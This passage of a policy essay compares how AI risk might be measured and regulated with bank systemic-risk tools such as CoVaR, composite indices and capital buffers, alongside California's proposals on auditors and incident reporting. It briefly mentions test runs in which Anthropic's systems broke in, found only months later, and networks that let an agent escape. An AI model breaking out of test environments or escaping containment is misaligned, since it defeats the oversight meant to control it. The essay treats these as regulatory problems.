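Auditors may hesitate to upset the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report recommends that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. That would weaken the commercial pressure, though both sides would still draw on the same small group of experts.

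California would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. This could help with incidents that a company knows about but prefers not to publicise, if the definition of a critical safety incident is broad enough to include them. A deadline doesn't help until the company notices the incident. Anthropic found its break-ins only when it reviewed old test runs, months after the first one.

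None of this was law when the report appeared, and the state legislature was not due to return until 7 December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may act faster than Congress. Wiblin, who supports the plan, considers a court challenge a bigger threat to it than an overriding federal law. He also doubts that developers could avoid the rules by leaving California, because they couldn't move all their researchers within a few months.

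## The case for and against combining the two

A government that tracks the sector's total risk and also scores each developer has to decide how far to combine the two measures. It could show them side by side on a dashboard, or merge them into a composite index, a single number calculated from several weighted indicators. It could also keep them separate and write one rule that responds to both, for instance by requiring more testing when the whole sector speeds up and stricter security from the most important developers. People call all three approaches "combining", but the evidence for them differs a great deal.

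### Showing both on a dashboard

A trend doesn't identify anyone to act on. If the sector's total risk doubles, officials still have to choose whose training run to inspect first. A ranking gives them a name but no sense of urgency, because some developer comes top in a safe year as well as in a dangerous one. Shares can also mislead without the total, because a developer's share can fall while its contribution rises. Reading both measures together leads to different decisions:

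| | Developer's own score is low | Developer's own score is high |
|---|---|---|
| Sector is advancing slowly | Routine reporting | Correct that developer's faults |
| Sector is advancing fast | Tighten the rules for everyone | Tighten the rules for everyone and inspect that developer first |

Sarma and colleagues argue that comparing several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive metric. They also suggest attaching triggers to particular quantities. For example, if AI had substantially automated more than 50% of AI research, planners would have to revise any scenario that assumed slow progress. A dashboard would show that automation had passed this threshold, whereas a merged index could stay level because another indicator had fallen.

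The drawback is that a dashboard with many alarms will nearly always have one on. Suppose each alarm has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, as in the earlier example. With ten independent alarms, at least one would be on in 89% of calm periods, and people could point to whichever alarm suited their argument. Officials therefore need to decide in advance how many alarms must agree. The table shows the choices for two independent alarms when a crisis follows 5% of periods.

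| Officials act when | Crises caught | False-alarm rate | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen alarm is on | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Either alarm is on | 96% | 36% | 12% |
| Both alarms are on | 64% | 4% | 46% |

Waiting for both alarms makes a warning much more credible but misses more than a third of crises. A second alarm helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the other two rows would be the same as the first.

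### Risk that builds in calm years

A stronger reason to combine the two measures is that a ranking made in a calm period can be wrong about who will matter in a crisis. Low volatility encourages financial firms to take more risk, a pattern economists call the volatility paradox, so measures based on current market movements can show the least risk while the danger builds.

Adrian and Brunnermeier's *CoVaR* deals with this by forecasting each firm's ΔCoVaR, the rise in the system's risk associated with that firm's distress. The forecast, called forward-ΔCoVaR, comes from a regression on past data:

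ΔCoVaR now = a + c × (market conditions h quarters ago) + b × (firm's characteristics h quarters ago) + error

After using the regression to estimate a, b and c, the analyst enters today's conditions and characteristics to predict the firm's ΔCoVaR h quarters from now. Adrian and Brunnermeier did this for one quarter, one year and two years ahead. The characteristics they used were the firm's size, its leverage (assets relative to equity), its reliance on short-term debt, and the number of quarters in a row that its ratio of market value to book value had been in the top tenth of firms.

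The weights in this forecast come from data, so nobody had to decide how much a boom should count compared with debt. In one version of the two-year forecast, an extra quarter in the most highly valued tenth raises the prediction by about as much as an increase in leverage from 15 to nearly 26.

During the credit boom of 2003 to 2006, the ordinary ΔCoVaR of the largest firms was low and the two-year forecast was high. Forecasts of ΔCoVaR made at the end of 2006 explained 36.6% of the differences between bank holding companies' ΔCoVaR in late 2008, while forecasts of each bank's own value at risk, made on the same date, explained only 1%. A bank's own riskiness therefore gave almost no help in identifying the banks that would be most closely tied to the system's distress.

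This is good evidence, but it covers one crisis, and the outcome being predicted is itself a statistical estimate. The forecasts also didn't improve steadily as the crisis approached. Those made at the end of 2007, with a year to go, explained just 17.8% of the differences.

A supervisor can use the equation to answer both questions, because market conditions raise or lower the forecast for every firm and a firm's characteristics set its forecast apart from the others. The two are separate terms in the sum, so an analyst can see which one changed.

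AI has a similar problem with calm periods. A developer may have a clean record this quarter only because its agents have few permissions, while it prepares to give them many more. But nobody could estimate the weights for AI in the same way, because the main two-year regression in *CoVaR* used 79,317 observations, and five AI developers observed every quarter would supply only 20 a year. A regulator can still borrow the forward-looking approach. It could ask each developer how many agents it plans to run in the next six months, with what access and under what supervision, and score those plans alongside the developer's current operations.

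### A test of 19 measures

Whether merging indicators improves a forecast is an empirical question, and Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015), in *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, tested it on banking. They collected 19 measures of systemic risk for the United States, some of them with data from as early as the 1920s, and a smaller set for Britain and continental Europe. Their method was as follows:

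1. Calculate each measure for the region's largest financial firms. Where a measure applies to single firms, as ΔCoVaR does, average it over the 20 largest.
2. Remove from the growth of industrial production whatever its own past could have predicted. The remainder is the economic shock.
3. Use each measure to predict the 20th percentile of the next quarter's shock, which is the level that the shock should fall below one time in five.
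4. Make every forecast using only earlier data, then compare it with what happened.

They chose a low percentile because financial distress can turn a mild downturn into a severe one, while its absence doesn't cause a boom. A forecast of the average could miss this asymmetry.

A forecast of the 20th percentile loses 0.8 for each point by which the outcome falls below it and 0.2 for each point by which the outcome exceeds it. If the forecast is −1 and the outcome is −3, the loss is 1.6. If the outcome is +1, the loss is 0.4. The forecast's score is

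score = 1 − (average loss of the forecast / average loss from using the historical 20th percentile)

A negative score means that the measure did worse than simply assuming the future would resemble the past.

Most measures looked useful when Giglio and colleagues fitted them to the full record, but far fewer did when tested on new data. Of the 14 measures with enough data for the longest American test, which began in 1950, eight did worse than the historical percentile and only four did significantly better. Only the volatility of financial firms' shares and CatFin were significant in every region and period. CatFin estimates how large an extreme loss on financial shares could be from the spread of returns across firms.

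Giglio and colleagues then tried several ways of combining the measures, including a simple average and a single regression on all of them. Their preferred method, partial quantile regression, gives more weight to the measures that have best predicted bad shocks. The table shows the scores as percentages.

| | US from 1950 | US from 1976 | US from 1990 | UK from 1990 | Europe from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
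| ΔCoVaR alone | −0.8 | −3.4 | −0.8 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| CatFin alone | 5.7 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| Simple average | −2.3 | −3.8 | −11.4 | −8.8 | −1.3 |
| All measures in one regression | −58.2 | −36.9 | 7.1 | −24.3 | 2.5 |
| Index weighted by past prediction | 6.4 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

The weighted index beat the historical percentile in all five tests, a better record than most of the individual measures had, although its gains in Britain and Europe were too small to be statistically significant. But CatFin alone did better than the index in four of the five tests, so the case for the index is that it protects against choosing the wrong measure. Nobody in 1950 could have known CatFin would do well, since economists proposed it only in 2012. The best measure also depended on what was being predicted. For a broader index of American economic activity, a measure of unusual movements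 in financial share prices was clearly the best, and CatFin's gain was not significant.

The simple average did worse in every column than using no measure at all. The single regression failed because it had so many adjustable weights that it could match chance patterns in past data that never recur, so it fitted the American data very well in hindsight, with a score of 33%.

Giglio and colleagues explain when an index should help by splitting each measure into three parts:

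measure = (danger to the economy) + (shared movement that doesn't harm the economy) + (the measure's own noise)

Averaging indicators reduces their independent errors but does not remove movements they share. If four indicators each have an independent error of 10 points, the error in their average is 5 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error in the average is 7.9 points, and adding more equally correlated indicators would not bring it below 7.1. The weighted index can reduce this problem because past downturns show which measures moved with the danger.

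Measures of AI capability probably share errors, since the time horizon and the capability index both favour tasks that a computer can grade. A burst of training on such tasks could raise both measures without raising the danger equally, and averaging them would not remove that error. No AI catastrophes have occurred from which to learn better weights, so an analyst would have to choose weights by judgement or use a simple average. The evidence from banking gives little reason to expect a simple average to work.

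A measure that ranks firms well may not give a good trend when added up across firms. In the American results, ΔCoVaR averaged over the largest firms was a poor guide to when the economy would suffer. Yet related measures can be good at distinguishing firms. *Systemic Risk Measures* (Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret, 2025) examined American financial firms from 1895 to 2023 and found that measures taken before a period of stress predicted share returns, lending and bank failures, and were especially good at showing which firms would fare worse than others. The two studies tested predictions of different outcomes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

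### What a single number hides

An index can hide important information even when the measurements behind it are accurate. Suppose each developer has a hazard score, for how dangerous its systems would be without safeguards, and a safeguard-gap score, for how far its safeguards fall short. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. Developer D has a very high hazard score and a low safeguard-gap score, while Developer E has middling scores on both.

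| | Hazard | Safeguard gap | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer D | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Developer E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The arithmetic mean gives developers D and E the same score. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two scores, ranks E as worse, while the maximum ranks D as worse. Each column uses the same data about the two companies, so the rankings differ only because of the formula.

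The right formula depends on the kind of harm. Multiplying the scores makes sense for criminal misuse of a public model, because the criminal needs both a dangerous model and a way past its safeguards. Concordia AI's risk index, which is highest for capable models with poor safety scores, follows similar reasoning. If someone steals the model and removes its safeguards, only the hazard matters, and D is clearly worse. The arithmetic mean fits neither case, because a 0.1-point reduction in the safeguard gap always offsets a 0.1-point increase in hazard, however dangerous the model is.

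The standard guide to building composite indices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. It uses the term "compensability" for the degree to which a good result on one indicator can make up for a bad result on another. Adding the indicators together allows full compensation, while taking their geometric mean allows less. The handbook says composite indices have real advantages because they are easier for the public to follow than a long list of indicators. It also warns that a badly built index can mislead people about policy, and it recommends testing how much the results depend on the choices made in building the index.

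The ranking of D and E changes easily with those choices. If hazard has weight w, D's arithmetic score is 0.1 + 0.8w and E's is always 0.5, so D is worse only if hazard gets more than half the weight. With a geometric mean, D is worse only if hazard gets more than about 73% of the weight. No experiment has established what the weight should be.

The ranking also depends on the scale. Suppose assessors score hazard relative to the most dangerous model in the sector, and a newcomer releases one that is twice as dangerous. The hazard scores of D and E both halve, to 0.45 and 0.25. Their arithmetic means become 0.275 and 0.375, so E looks worse than D although neither has changed. Many safety scores also show only an order, like the levels in Anthropic's first safety policy. If 0.9 means only "more dangerous than 0.5", an assessor could square the original hazard scores without losing any information.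 D's mean would then be 0.455 and E's 0.375, so D would look worse than E.

Critics object that the designers of composite indices often have little basis for such choices. Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, called many of these indices "mashup indices" because neither theory nor practice gave much guidance on how to build them. He also showed that a more sophisticated formula can create new problems. In 2010 the United Nations changed its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, partly so that a country could no longer fully offset failure in one area with success in another. Ravallion found that the new formula put a much lower value on an extra year of life in poor countries than in rich ones, which few people would have chosen openly.

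The geometric mean has a similar hidden trade-off for Developer D. If D's hazard rises from 0.9 to 1.0, its score stays at 0.3 as long as its safeguard gap falls from 0.1 to 0.09. An improvement in safeguards that is probably too small to measure would offset an increase in hazard ten times as large. If assessors scored the gap as zero, the index would be zero however dangerous the model was, much as Mehta's ECAR falls close to zero for a model in a sealed test.

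Merging the trend with the ranking also combines their errors. The most natural way to merge them is to multiply the sector's total risk by a developer's share, which gives the developer's contribution. Suppose the estimate of the total could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the share by a factor of two. The contribution could then be wrong by a factor of six in the worst case, or about 3.7 if the errors are independent and of typical size. Both figures are larger than the error in either part. An official who wants only to compare developers gains nothing from this multiplication, because the total is the same for all of them.

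Averaging the trend and the developer's score would be worse still, because a fall in one can hide a rise in the other. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1 the sector scores 0.8 and a developer scores 0.2, so the average is 0.5. If a year later the sector has slowed to 0.4 and the developer's hazard has tripled to 0.6, the average is still 0.5, and an official watching only that figure would miss that the developer had become far more dangerous.

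A merged index is hard to justify unless its formula is based on an account of how the harm happens or its weights come from past outcomes. For misuse of a public model, multiplying hazard by the share of attacks that get through meets the first condition. A broad index of "AI risk" that also covers theft, loss of control and the sector's rate of progress meets neither condition.

### How bank rules keep the measurements apart

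Bank supervisors measure the credit cycle and a bank's importance separately, convert each measurement into a capital requirement, and add the requirements together.

The countercyclical capital buffer starts from the credit-to-GDP gap. Under the Basel Committee's guidance, the suggested buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points and reaches 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when the gap is 10 points, rising linearly in between. At a gap of 6 points, the suggested buffer is therefore 1.25%. Mehta calls this approach guided discretion, because national authorities make the final decision but must publicly explain it in relation to the common suggested figure.

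The surcharge for important banks comes from their Basel score, and the earlier example of a bank with 360 points needed an extra 2%. Putting the two together gives these requirements on top of the minimum that every bank must meet:

| | Credit gap below 2 points | Credit gap of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with a score below 130 | 0% | 1.25% |
| Bank with a score of 360 | 2% | 3.25% |

Neither part can fall below zero, so a low reading on one can't reduce the capital required by the other. An important bank keeps its full surcharge when the credit market is quiet, and a small bank still has to hold more capital in a boom. If supervisors averaged the credit gap and the importance score before setting the requirement, a low value on one would offset a high value on the other.

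Calculating the two measures separately also makes mistakes easier to find. If the credit gap gives a false alarm, authorities can lower the credit-cycle buffer without reconsidering which banks are important. Each measure can also have its own timetable. Supervisors update the importance score once a year because it changes slowly, but authorities may need to release the credit-cycle buffer as soon as a crisis begins.

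The addition at the end makes sense because capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. A bank that holds 3.25% more capital can use all of it to cover losses from a national recession or from its own trading.

AI has no such common unit. A thousand hours of testing can't make up for a network that lets an agent escape, and better protection against theft doesn't help if the developer's own staff misuse the model. An AI rule would therefore have to tie the two measurements to separate controls. It might require all developers to test new models for longer before deploying them internally when the sector is moving fast, and require stronger isolation and an outside auditor for a developer with a high score. Mehta's proposal broadly follows this pattern, with separate mechanisms for surges and for important developers.

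When both measurements affect the same control, the regulator has to choose how to combine them. Suppose the minimum is 1,000 hours of testing, a surge adds 50% and an important developer needs 30% more. Adding the increases gives 1,800 hours, and multiplying them gives 1,950. Multiplying is right if a surge is more dangerous at an important developer than elsewhere. That seems plausible for AI, but nobody has evidence on how much more dangerous it is.

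### Fast cycles and few developers

The separation works in banking partly because credit cycles last for years, so authorities can give banks up to a year's notice of a higher capital buffer. AI time horizons that doubled every four months would grow eightfold in a year.

Mehta concedes that AI may move too fast for the kind of judgement that bank supervisors exercise. The alternative is to decide the response in advance, so that crossing a threshold tightens the controls immediately, with discussion afterwards. Measuring a surge over only a few months is also less reliable. Three months might include only one major release from each developer, and a few releases falling just before or after the end of a quarter could look like a surge or a pause.

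A more basic problem is that there are few developers, so the trend and the ranking aren't independent. A single company's release can make any trend based on the world's best model jump, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with METR's record time horizon.

A sum over developers has a milder version of the same fault. Suppose five developers each have a hazard of 20 points, and one of them, A, triples its hazard to 60. The sector's total rises 40%, from 100 to 140. A now faces stricter controls twice, once for its own score and once for the surge it caused. The other four also face stricter controls, although they have done nothing new. That may be reasonable if they are likely to race to catch up, but it also gives A a way to burden its rivals.

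One possible correction is to leave each developer out when measuring the trend for that developer. Adrian and Brunnermeier tested a similar change by removing each firm from the financial system before estimating its ΔCoVaR. The estimated effect of a firm's size on its two-year forecast fell by only about 4%, because a single firm is usually a small part of a sample of 1,823.

With five AI developers, the correction would have a large and perverse effect. Without A, the sector hasn't changed, so A would face no surge requirement. Without B, the sector has grown from 80 to 120, so B would face a requirement based on 50% growth. A would be the only developer to avoid the requirement, even though it caused the surge. The correction is fair only if A's own score leads to controls at least as strict as the surge requirement.

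A better approach is to publish more than one figure for the trend. In this example the total grows by 40%, but the median growth among the five developers is zero. If all five had grown by 40%, both figures would be 40%. A regulator could tighten the rules for everyone when the median rises, and deal with A through its own score when only the total rises. The regulator would need to track both figures, because two of the five developers could grow sharply without changing the median.

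### When no rescue is possible

AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can step in to rescue failing banks, so a combined rule should risk false alarms rather than missed dangers. An AI regulator should generally tighten controls when either measurement reaches a warning level, and relax them only when both have fallen.

In the example with two alarms, acting when either one is on catches 96% of crises but leaves the controls on in 36% of calm periods. Companies could accept that many false alarms for cheap precautions, such as more frequent reports, extra checks on test environments and longer logs of what agents do. Halting a training run is much more expensive, so a regulator could reserve it for periods when both alarms are on. Of those warnings, 46% would be right, compared with 12% when the regulator acts on either alarm.

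Such a rule also needs an exception like Mehta's for a model that crosses a declared danger threshold. If testers find that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the regulator should be able to act on that finding alone, because both alarms are only substitutes for such evidence.
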